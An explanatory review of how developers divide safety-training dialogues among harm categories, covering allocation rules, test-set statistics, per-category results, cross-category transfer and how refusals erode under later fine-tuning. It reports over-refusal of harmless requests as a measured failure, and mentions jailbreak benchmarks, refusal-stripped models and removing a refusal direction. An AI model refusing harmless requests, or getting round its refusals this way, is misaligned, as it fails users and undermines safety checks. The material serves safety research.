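# How to divide safety training examples among harm categories: by frequency, by severity or evenly

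## The decision and the three rules

Large language models learn to decline harmful requests mostly from examples. A developer gathers short conversations, called safety dialogues, in which a user makes a harmful or borderline request and the assistant declines or answers safely. The developer then trains the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. In a typical dialogue, the user asks how to make counterfeit money, and the assistant replies that it cannot help because counterfeiting is a crime with heavy penalties.

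Developers sort safety dialogues into harm categories, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. The supply of dialogues is limited, so more dialogues about fraud mean fewer for the other categories. The allocation is the number or share of dialogues that each category gets. A developer can base it on how often people make each kind of request in practice or on how bad the harm would be, or can give every category the same number. With the same total, one rule can give a category eighty times as many dialogues as another rule would.

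### Where safety dialogues enter training

Developers can add safety dialogues at any stage of a language model's training. Pretraining comes first and uses a huge body of general text. Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations, and in preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) places most safety training after pretraining but also describes a growing line of work that starts earlier.

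*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) belongs to that line of work. The researchers took web pages that their classifiers had rated 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 harm scale, had a language model rewrite each page as a request and a polite refusal, and added the results to the pretraining text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused this material along with safer rewrites of harmful pages. They introduced it at the start, after 20% or after 60% of a 600-billion-token run (a token is a word or piece of a word). The 60% point is close to mid-training. More safety text did not consistently make the model safer, so timing seems to matter as well as quantity.

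Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used 256 safety dialogues alongside 1,024 ordinary instructions. For preference training of its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia paired a safe answer with an unsafe one for each harmful prompt, and a helpful answer with a needless refusal for each harmless prompt. The prompts came from the same datasets as in fine-tuning, in similar proportions. An allocation chosen for one stage can therefore carry over into the next without anyone reconsidering it.

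Most measurements of how much safety data a model needs come from fine-tuning, so applying them to dialogues scattered through billions of tokens of pretraining text is an extrapolation.

### The two errors

The harmful response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers unsafely. Many papers call it the attack success rate. The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. One of Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models gave the same stock apology when asked about blowing up a balloon as when asked about blowing up a house.

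A developer has to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first measure. Kim and Kim report results for two versions of Mistral-7B. The released instruction-tuned version complied with 69% of the harmful requests in the test set AdvBench and 96% of the harmless look-alikes in another, XSTest. The base version, after their own fine-tuning with 256 safety dialogues, complied with 1% and 49%, so each test alone would favor a different model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) avoids relying on one measure by plotting the refusal rates for both kinds of request together at each training checkpoint.

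Scoring rules vary so much that rates from different studies are hard to compare. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of refusals, counts an answer as unsafe if it gives substantial help with the request, even when it opens with an apology. On harmless requests, Kim and Kim are stricter than most and count a useful answer with a cautionary disclaimer as a refusal. Maini and colleagues count partial refusals as over-refusal but off-topic answers as compliance.

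### What limits the total

Over-refusal is one reason to limit the number of safety dialogues. With 256 dialogues, Kim and Kim's Llama-3.1-8B model complied with only 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, so there was little left to gain from adding more. When they raised the number to 2,048, the model's compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 39% to 35% on XSTest and from 41% to 33% on OKTest, a similar set.

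The effect depends heavily on how the answers are worded. Most answers in Kim and Kim's source data combined a stock refusal sentence with a rationale that explained what was wrong with the request. When the researchers kept only the stock sentence, XSTest compliance fell from 48% to 16% over the same increase. When they kept only the rationale, compliance barely changed on Llama (71% to 70%) but fell from 65% to 54% on Qwen2.5-7B.

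A developer can also reduce refusals of harmless requests by adding contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each paired with a helpful answer. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on refusals alone declined 32–36% of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attacks lowered this to 14–17%, but attack success on the WildJailbreak test rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one variant and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another. The added prompts also doubled the size of the training set. If the total had been fixed, they would have replaced half of the refusal examples.

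Pretraining may behave differently. Sam and colleagues found slightly better compliance with ordinary harmless requests when the safety material came early. Maini and colleagues saw no loss on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, though they acknowledge a modest loss in their introduction.

The cost of writing and checking dialogues also differs between categories. For *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a model that classifies content and does not answer users, the developers generated synthetic examples of harms that were scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. Anyone writing refusals about child sexual exploitation faces similar obstacles. Machine generation makes the writing cheap, but someone still has to check the output.

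Finally, each safety dialogue takes the place of an ordinary one. Refusals made up about 10% of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 5% safety data was often enough for a model to answer some 95% of toxic prompts safely. Both figures are totals and don't show how to divide the examples among harm categories.

### One budget under three rules

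Suppose a budget of N dialogues is to be divided among K harm categories. Prevalence weighting allocates dialogues in proportion to how often each category occurs in real requests, so category i receives N × pᵢ, where pᵢ is its share of harmful requests. Severity weighting allocates them in proportion to how bad the harm would be if the model complied, regardless of frequency, so category i receives N × sᵢ / Σs, where sᵢ is its severity score and Σs is the sum of all the scores. Uniform allocation gives every category the same number, N / K.

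The table applies the rules to 1,000 dialogues. The frequencies and severity scores are invented.

| Harm category | Share of harmful requests | Severity score | Prevalence weighting | Severity weighting | Uniform allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 50% | 1 | 500 | 10 | 250 |
| Fraud | 35% | 4 | 350 | 40 | 250 |
| Self-harm | 14% | 15 | 140 | 150 | 250 |
| Weapons | 1% | 80 | 10 | 800 | 250 |

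Weapons gets 10 dialogues under prevalence weighting, 800 under severity weighting and 250 under an even split. Harassment falls from 500 under prevalence weighting to 10 under severity weighting, while self-harm gets about the same from both. The severity column also depends heavily on the scale used to score the harms. If the developer had ranked the four harms from 1 to 4 instead, weapons would get 400 dialogues and harassment 100.

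Uniform allocation needs no estimate of frequency or severity, which makes it convenient for experiments. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), for instance, compares training sets with 20, 50 and 100 safe samples in each of four categories.

None of the rules accounts for how much an extra dialogue reduces harmful responses. The reduction depends on the response curve, which is the harmful response rate in a category as a function of the number of safety dialogues trained on. If the rate for harassment is already close to zero after 100 dialogues, most of the 500 that prevalence weighting assigns to it are wasted. The reduction also depends on cross-category transfer, which is the improvement in one harm category caused by safety dialogues from another. Ten weapons dialogues might be plenty if a model that has learned to refuse fraud also refuses weapons requests, but far too few otherwise.

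A common-sense fix is to set a floor, a minimum number of safety dialogues that every category receives regardless of its weight. In the example, a floor of 100 splits 400 dialogues evenly, and prevalence weighting divides the other 600. Weapons then gets 106 dialogues and harassment gets 400.

Allocation also affects where over-refusal occurs. Kim and Kim trained models on rationales alone, except for requests containing one chosen keyword, which kept the stock refusal sentence. When the keyword was "shoot", the Llama model's compliance with harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for example) fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with harmless "drug" questions did not change. Some of the effect spread to other topics, since compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever other keyword the researchers chose. Still, a developer who puts 800 of 1,000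 refusals into weapons should expect much of the over-refusal to affect harmless questions that sound like weapons questions.

### The list of categories is part of the allocation

Suppose the developer in the example splits fraud into card fraud, investment scams and phishing. The list now has six entries, so uniform allocation gives each about 167 dialogues, and the total for fraud rises from 250 to 500. Fraud used to have as many dialogues as harassment and now has three times as many, though users' requests haven't changed. On a long list, the same split nearly triples fraud's share of the budget, from 2.3% (one class out of 44) to 6.5% (three out of 46).

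Severity weighting has the same weakness if each piece of a split category keeps the parent's score. There is no obvious reason to change the score, since a phishing page does the same damage under either label. Fraud would then rise from 40 dialogues to 111. Prevalence weighting avoids this problem because the frequencies of the pieces add up to the frequency of the original category.

Real lists differ by more than this. Xie and colleagues merged the lists of ten earlier datasets and split broad headings such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower ones, including fraud and animal-related crimes, to produce 44 classes. One class covers only violations of personal information. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports results for personal data leaks, harmful political influence and defamation under the single heading "Sensitive Information". An even split would give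 personal data a full category's share of examples under the first list, but only part of one under the second.

A dataset that is even under one list of categories can also be uneven under another. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of its 44 classes. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, researchers re-sorted these requests into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept the 353 that the classifier rated unsafe. They wanted ten per category, but SORRY-Bench didn't have enough for every category and, judging by the final counts, they took eight from real chats.

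Some dialogues fit two categories at once. Maini and colleagues drew up search phrases for 14 kinds of harm in web text, and "counterfeit goods" appears under both non-violent crimes and intellectual property. A developer needs a rule for such cases, and the rule changes the counts. Take 100 dialogues about blackmail, which is both harassment and fraud, and a quota of 250 for each category:

- With one label per dialogue, say fraud, 500 dialogues fill the two quotas, but the model sees 350 that involve harassment.
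- If blackmail counts fully towards both quotas, 400 dialogues fill them and 100 places come free for something else.
- If it counts half towards each, the two quotas again take 500 dialogues, and 300 of them involve harassment.

OpenAI's scheme assigns each prompt to a category. Any of these conventions can work, but "250 fraud dialogues" means something different under each.

### Pool, traffic and test set

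The percentages in a discussion of allocation can describe three different things, which writers sometimes confuse. The pool mixture is the category shares that a collected dataset happens to have. Traffic is the mix of requests that users send to a deployed model. The test set has its own shares, which its makers chose or inherited.

The mix of harm categories in a pool of training examples depends on how the examples were collected. Maini and colleagues started from harmful web pages, so their dialogues reflect what people publish, which may differ from what people ask an assistant for. Xie and colleagues found that earlier safety datasets were heavily skewed, with self-harm less than a third as common as fraud. Training on a whole pool without adjusting the mix therefore also divides the examples among categories, but in proportions nobody chose.

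Logs of real conversations are closer to actual traffic, though each log covers only one service's users and is filtered before anyone counts the prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats. The paper keeps only single-turn English prompts that two automatic checks flagged as unsafe, which leaves 19,829, concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Its 200-prompt test set includes at most 25 prompts from each category. This cap is sensible for a test that should cover many harms, but it means the test set no longer shows how often people ask for each.

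A test can favour the same harm categories as the training set even when the two use different requests. In *ReSI* (2026), the training dialogues come from one part of WildJailbreak, with 128 requests held back for validation, and a main test uses 2,000 requests from another part. This guards against memorised answers, but if both parts share the same skew, the test will give the most weight to the categories that the training set favoured. The researchers also ran outside tests, including 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 250 harmless ones from XSTest.

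The share of each category in a test set can change how safe a model appears. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests about harassment, fraud and self-harm and to 40% of requests about weapons. Its harmful response rate is 11.5% on a test set with equal numbers from the four categories, but 2.4% on traffic with the frequencies in the table. Prevalence weighting will therefore tend to look better when tested on traffic than on the equal test set. A developer who records the rate for each category can calculate either average afterwards.

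## How many examples a category needs before refusals become reliable

A harm category has enough safety dialogues when training on them brings its harmful response rate below some acceptable level. To find how many dialogues that takes, a developer has to measure low rates in each category separately, and many tests contain too few requests per category to do this.

### What a clean test result means

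A model that refuses all ten test requests about weapons could still give unsafe answers to one such request in four. If a model gives unsafe answers to a proportion p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for all but the smallest tests. For ten requests, the bound is 26%.

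| Test requests in the category | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

SORRY-Bench has ten requests per class, so a model with a true failure rate of 5% in every class would show no failures in about 26 of the 44 classes by chance. A developer who moved training dialogues from those 26 classes to the other 18 would be reacting to noise. A developer comparing two categories needs about 430 requests in each to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level.

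These figures are right only if the grader makes no mistakes. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked their automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, against human annotators on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. The annotators disagreed with 13 of the grader's 100 "safe" verdicts but only one of its 100 "unsafe" verdicts, so nearly all its errors were unsafe responses that it had passed. The sample included answers from models without safety training, so the grader may miss fewer unsafe answers from a well-trained model. Still, a developer whose grader makes such errors can't show that the true rate of unsafe answers is below 1%, however many requests it runs.

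Training also adds noise. When the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B three times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, its harmful response rate on AdvBench averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single run could easily make a category look better or worse than it is.

Reliability needs to be defined as a maximum failure rate. A rate under 1% in every category is a reasonable target for serious harms, but confirming it across 11 categories takes about 3,300 test requests without a single failure.

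### Estimates for the total

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement that later work still cites. The researchers drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to provoke a model into harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5 turn each question into an instruction and write a safe reply, usually a refusal. They then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on the mixtures.

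LLaMA 7B trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples, and the researchers judged 500 to 1,000, or 2–5% of the training set, enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled malicious ones.

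"Substantial reduction" falls well short of the reliability described above. The main measure was an average of harmfulness scores assigned by a second model, so there is no failure rate on which to put a confidence bound. One of the tests also suggests that the effect of adding examples varies by harm. Its prompts requested dangerous everyday advice, such as reasons to push a potato into a car's exhaust pipe, and the model kept complying less as the researchers added data. They measured this by counting answers that opened with "No" or "I am sorry", so the result isn't strictly comparable with the harmfulness scores. But a model could plausibly need more examples for requests that contain no obviously alarming words.

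These sizes are totals across all categories. Bianchi and colleagues had no category labels for their instructions and acknowledge that they don't know whether their models were more harmful in some categories than in others. If spread evenly, 500 to 1,000 examples would give each category about 45–91 with 11 categories, or 11–23 with 44. But the examples were drawn at random from an existing pool, so a category that made up 1% of the pool would have had only about 5–10. Nobody tested whether the models refused reliably in such a category.

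The wording of the examples matters as well as their number. In the study, models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on instructions. A category with 90 dialogues all in the same form may therefore be less well covered than the count suggests.

Kim and Kim's runs with up to 2,048 safety dialogues also varied only the total number, so they don't show how refusal reliability in any single category changes with its number of examples.

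### One training set, category by category

Kumar and colleagues come closer, because they labelled both their training prompts and their test prompts by harm category. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. Each training example has a prompt x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, and training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

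π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability a fixed earlier copy of the model gives it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, compared with the earlier copy. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting away from that copy. A preference pair carries more information than a safety dialogue because it also includes an example of what to avoid, so counts of the two aren't interchangeable.

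The pairs came from two public datasets containing 92,840 pairs in total. Most were unusable. In one dataset, 82% of the "preferred" answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. Filtering left 10,931 pairs, of which about 7,370 were used to train each model. The models were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. Before the new training, they gave harmful responses to 73–94% of requests, depending on the model and test.

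The table combines the three models' results on requests from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test set, HEx-PHI. Each category's approximate number of pairs is its share multiplied by 7,370. The last column refers to a modified training method.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Approximate pairs | Harmful response rate, standard DPO | Harmful response rate, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
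| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 2,020 | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 1,920 | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 900 | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 780 | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 740 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 250 | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 185 | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 155 | 24.2% | 3.8% |
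| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 155 | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 125 | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 95 | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 65 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under standard DPO, the categories with less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined harmful response rate of 29.7%, against 16.5% for the rest. The second figure includes the "other" category, where, judging by the labels, many requests seem not to have been clearly harmful. Without that category, the rate for well-covered categories drops to about 13.8%, so thinly covered categories fail about twice as often on average.

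Individual categories follow this pattern much less closely. Hate and illegal activity had almost the same number of pairs, yet the models failed three times as often on illegal activity. The models had no failures on child sexual abuse, which had the fewest pairs, but failed 42% of the time on professional advice, which had slightly more. For the 11 named categories, the rank correlation between training share and safety is 0.34, where 1 would mean that more coverage always went with fewer failures. Leaving out child sexual abuse raises it to 0.78, and a result that depends this much on one category is weak evidence for a general curve relating coverage to failures.

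The larger problem is that nobody varied each category's share of the examples. A response curve would need results for the same harm at different counts, and the table has only one count for each harm. Categories also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the number of examples. Requests for campaign material or medical advice are often legitimate, so the line between a safe and an unsafe answer is hard to learn. The "other" category fits this explanation, since it had about 780 pairs and the highest failure rate in the table.

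The models had already been through safety training once, and removing refusals may work better for some harms than for others. The table doesn't show how the models did before the new training, so the zero failures for child sexual abuse could mean that 65 pairs were enough or that the models had never stopped refusing. Training on other categories may also have helped. The test for this category was small too, since AdvBench has 520 requests, SORRY-Bench 440 and HEx-PHI about 300, and a 1.8% share of the total is about 23 requests. With no failures on 23 requests, the upper bound on a single model's failure rate is 12%. Testing three models on the same 23 requests tightens that bound somewhat, but less than 69 different requests would.

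Even within a category, training and test prompts can differ. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their training prompts from those of each test set. It scored 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One prompt in the source data asks how to hide a license plate to get free gas, while one in AdvBench asks for a plan to steal a company's secrets and sell them to a competitor. The "illegal activity" category plausibly covers both, so some of its 1,920 pairs may have done little to improve refusals of the test requests.

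### The same examples with a different training method

The last column of the table comes from the same data. The researchers measured each pair's difficulty by having the untrained model answer the prompt and checking whether its answer was closer to the safe answer or the unsafe one. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal groups. Within each group, training started with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. After each group, the newly trained model replaced the fixed copy in the DPO formula.

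With this staged training, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in thinly covered categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. Reordering explains only part of the improvement. Across all models and tests, the harmful response rate averaged 23.5% with standard DPO, 19.3% with a fixed easy-to-hard order, 13.9% when harder pairs were admitted gradually without replacing the copy, and 9.9% with the full method.

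For malware, the rate dropped from 24.2% with standard DPO to 3.8% with the staged method, using the same 155 or so pairs. A developer who wanted a rate below 5% would have concluded from the first result that malware needed many more examples, and from the second that it already had enough. The number of examples a category needs therefore depends on the training method, and anyone who changes the method has to measure it again. Staged training still left a difference between categories. Excluding the "other" category, well-covered harms had a rate of about 2.3%, and thinly covered ones failed about three times as often.

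Kumar and colleagues also trained two of the models on smaller random portions of the data, which shows how the results change with the total number of examples. After staged training, LLaMA-3-8B's average harmful response rate was 12% with about 4,400 pairs, 10% with 6,600 and 11% with 8,700. Qwen3-8B's rates were 46%, 16% and 4%. LLaMA had levelled off by half the data, while Qwen was still improving steeply at the end. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference between the models at half the data is too large to be explained by noise of the size seen elsewhere in the study.

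More data can also make the results worse. The researchers built a second training set of 36,293 pairs, nearly five times the size of the original. After standard DPO on this set, LLaMA-3-8B had an average harmful response rate of 72%, compared with 22% for the smaller set. The larger set was noisier, and much of the added data was repetition, since its pairs came from fewer than 5,000 prompts, with about ten pairs for each. When a category's examples are machine-generated variations on a few requests, the number of distinct requests is probably a better measure of coverage than the number of pairs.

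### The missing experiment

To measure a response curve for fraud, a developer would train copies of the same model with, say, 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 fraud dialogues, while keeping every other harm category fixed. Ordinary conversations would replace the missing fraud dialogues to keep the total amount of training the same. The developer would then test each model on several hundred new fraud requests. The run with no fraud dialogues matters most for interpreting the results, because it shows how often the model refuses fraud requests without any training on fraud.

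A limited search found no experiment of this kind for fine-tuning or pretraining, though one may exist. *Dialectics of Alignment* changes all four of its categories together, so it can't separate the effect of a category's own examples from that of examples in the other three.

Computing time seems manageable, at least for small models. Kumar and colleagues estimate that their main experiments, which involved 45 trained models, took 450–600 hours on a single workstation graphics card, or 10–13 hours per model including evaluation. Testing six example counts with three runs each would take 18 models, or roughly 180–240 hours for one category and 2,000–2,600 hours for 11. Writing and checking several hundred good test requests for each category may well be harder.

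### Amounts in pretraining

The evidence on pretraining is even less detailed. Maini and colleagues built several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding one kind of safety material at a time. They fine-tuned every version for safety, and then on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. They then measured the attack success rate.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the maths fine-tuning |
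|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of unsafe pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts as well | 20.0% |

Refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points. This compares using none of the dialogues with using all of them, so it doesn't show how many are needed before the benefit levels off. Maini and colleagues report 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, but in describing the refusal dialogues they don't say how many there were or how they were split between harm categories. The prompt that generated the dialogues lists eight groups of harm, including harassment, malware, fraud and privacy. Weapons and self-harm aren't listed separately, though "physical harm" could cover both.

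Results from fine-tuning are hard to convert into amounts for pretraining. In the mixture that Bianchi's group judged sufficient, 1,000 safety examples made up about 5% of the training set. If a dialogue takes 200 tokens, 1,000 dialogues would make up about 0.00003% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, while 5% of the run would be 150 million dialogues. These amounts differ by five orders of magnitude, and none of these studies tests whether a model needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share. Sam and colleagues found that more safety text didn't consistently help, which is a reason to doubt that either rule holds on its own.

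### Whether refusals last

Most models go through further training after they learn to refuse, so a refusal rate measured before that training can be misleading. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 9,000 ordinary instructions, then on 10,000 harmless instructions alone. They tested the models on AdvBench before and after the second step, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

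When the safe answers were stock refusals, the three models had harmful response rates of 24–49% after the initial training. That is poor for 1,000 examples, the most that Bianchi and colleagues thought necessary, although the models, tests and scoring all differ. The rates rose to 75–87% after the models were trained on harmless instructions. When the safe answers explained what was wrong with the particular request, the rates were lower, at 11–35% after the initial training and 59–70% after the harmless instructions.

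A low initial rate of harmful answers gave little protection against the effects of further training. In a separate experiment with DPO, Zhang and colleagues trained a Mistral model on preference data from 10,000 prompts until it gave harmful answers to 0.06% of AdvBench requests. After further training on harmless instructions, that rate rose to 75%. A developer who had drawn a response curve before the further training would have concluded that the category had more than enough examples.

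The researchers explain this by saying that models learn stock refusals as a narrow habit. In one of their tests, a model learned to repeat a fixed refusal on new harmful requests within about 100 training steps, about as fast as it learned to repeat an unrelated sentence. If their explanation is right, a response curve that flattens early may only mean that the model has learned the refusal sentence. It may have learned much less about which requests are harmful and why.

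Zhang and colleagues don't break their results down by category, so they don't show whether harms with fewer training examples lose their refusals sooner. It seems plausible that a category with 65 examples would start failing after less later training. But refusal may instead be largely one shared behaviour, in which case later training would weaken it in every category at once. Running the same category-level tests before and after the later fine-tuning would show which is right. Until someone does this, a developer should set the number of examples in each category by the finished model's failure rate, since a number that looks sufficient halfway through training may not be enough by the end.

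## How far refusals carry over between categories

The more safety training in one harm category carries over to the others, the less a developer loses by choosing the wrong allocation rule. If a dialogue from any category reduced harmful responses equally in all of them, the split wouldn't matter, and a developer could write whichever dialogues were cheapest. If each dialogue helped only in its own category, the model would stay as unsafe in any category without dialogues as it was before training.

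### The transfer table

A transfer table records these effects for every pair of categories. The entry Tᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, is the drop in category i's harmful response rate per safety dialogue from category j. If the effects simply add up, the rate in category i after training is

rᵢ = rᵢ⁰ − Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ nⱼ

where rᵢ⁰ is the rate before training and nⱼ is the number of dialogues from category j. The numbers in this example are invented and give the drop in percentage points per 100 dialogues.

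| Category tested | 100 fraud dialogues | 100 harassment dialogues | 100 weapons dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Harassment | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Weapons | 4 | 1 | 12 |

Suppose the model starts with a harmful response rate of 60% in every category and the developer has 300 dialogues. An even split lowers the weapons rate to 43%, with fraud dialogues contributing 4 points, harassment 1 and weapons 12. A split of 150 for fraud, 140 for harassment and 10 for weapons lowers it by 6 + 1.4 + 1.2 points, to about 51%, a difference of about 8 points between the splits. With no transfer (every entry off the diagonal set to zero), the two splits give 48% and 59%, a difference of 11 points. With full transfer (every entry set to 12), every split gives 24%.

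The table needn't be symmetrical. In the example, weapons dialogues improve refusals on fraud twice as much as the reverse. The entries also change during training, because a category whose rate is already close to zero can't improve much further. A table measured with 100 dialogues per category could be badly wrong at 1,000.

A developer can fill in one column by training on a single category and testing on all of them. In a leave-one-category-out test, the developer instead trains on every category except one and tests on the missing one. This measures the combined effect of all the other categories on that row, which a developer needs to know for a harm that nobody has written dialogues for. Suppose the harmful response rate for weapons is 80% before training, 20% after training on everything except weapons, and 5% after training on the full set. The other categories then account for 60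 of the 75 percentage points of improvement.

Overlap between categories can easily spoil the test. If weapons dialogues are left out of training, a harassment dialogue about threatening someone with a gun has to be removed too, because it also teaches the model something about weapons. Ordinary conversations should replace the removed dialogues, as when measuring a response curve, because extra fraud dialogues would produce a gain of their own.

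### Training on one harm and testing on another

A limited search found no study that left out each category in turn and measured refusals. In the closest experiment it found, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, 2026) trained a model on one category and tested it on a distant one. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

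They then fine-tuned copies of this model on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered a broad range of harms for some copies, only harassment for others, and only illegal activity for the rest. The researchers tested every model on harmful requests in general. They also tested the harassment models on chemical and biological weapons and the illegal-activity models on misinformation, pairs they chose to be as far apart in meaning as possible. Two other language models checked 700 candidate prompts for each single-category set. They flagged two harassment prompts for chemical or biological content and no illegal-activity prompts for misinformation.

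All the narrowly trained models were much safer than the original, including on the categories missing from their training. Even the worst of them had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower, but more than a third of its answers were still harmful, far more than a developer would want for weapons. The broadly trained models were safer than the narrow ones with the same number of safety examples, so the allocation made a difference. Their advantage may have come partly from training on examples of the tested harms and partly from variety in general. Leaving one category out of the broad training and testing on it would separate the two effects.

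Transfer also depended on which of four written codes the training answers followed: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, or one that made the assistant subordinate to humans. A larger model had revised each answer to fit one of these codes. After broad training, models trained on the first three codes were about equally safe on misinformation, but after training on illegal activity alone, the consequentialist model was less safe on misinformation than the other two. Transfer results measured with one style of refusal may therefore not hold for another.

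Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out a character the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. As evidence, they asked models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. Training a model on consequentialist answers made it agree more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones, even though its safety examples covered only harassment or illegal activity. If they are right, a few hundred dialogues about one harm can change a model's behaviour widely, but how widely depends on what it learned in pretraining.

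Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) come closer to a full transfer table in *C-ΔΘ*, though they edited models that already refused many harmful requests. For each of five categories, they calculated a change to a small part of the model's weights that strengthened refusals in that category. They then tested each edited model on groups of requests from SORRY-Bench. These are the refusal rates for Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google.

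| Requests tested | Unedited | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual content edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 64% | 93% | 85% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hate | 65% | 93% | 84% | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Health | 10% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Legal | 30% | 95% | 55% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Sexual content | 70% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 90% | 98% |

An edit made for one category often raised refusals in another as much as that category's own edit did. The crime edit raised refusals of requests in the legal category more than the legal edit did. Transfer was even stronger in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, where every edited version refused at least 80% of the requests in every group.

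The health and legal rows look weaker, but judging by the steps between the percentages, they seem to be based on only about 10 and 20 requests respectively. If so, one answer would change the health rate by ten points, and the difference between 50% and 70% could easily be chance. Kasliwal and colleagues also ran each edit with only one random seed.

In their larger main test, refusal rates were again low for health and legal requests. Gemma refused 91% of harmful crime requests after the crime edit, but only 52% of health requests after the health edit and 37% of legal requests after the legal edit. The researchers had limited the strength of each edit to keep refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or 15% for health and legal. A stronger edit might have stopped more harmful answers in those two categories, but with more refusals of harmless prompts.

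These results can't be used to fill in the entries Tᵢⱼ for a training budget, because they measure the effect of editing a model rather than training it on a given number of dialogues. Before the edits, the models had also been through safety training that presumably covered many kinds of harm, so an edit for crime may have made them refuse more of what they already recognised as harmful. That is easier than teaching them about a new harm.

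### What different refusals share inside a model

Researchers can also guess at transfer by studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt is called a direction, and adding it to the activations or removing it can change the model's behaviour. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction governs refusal. Removing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal depended only on this direction, training dialogues about any harm might strengthen the same mechanism, and transfer would be nearly complete.

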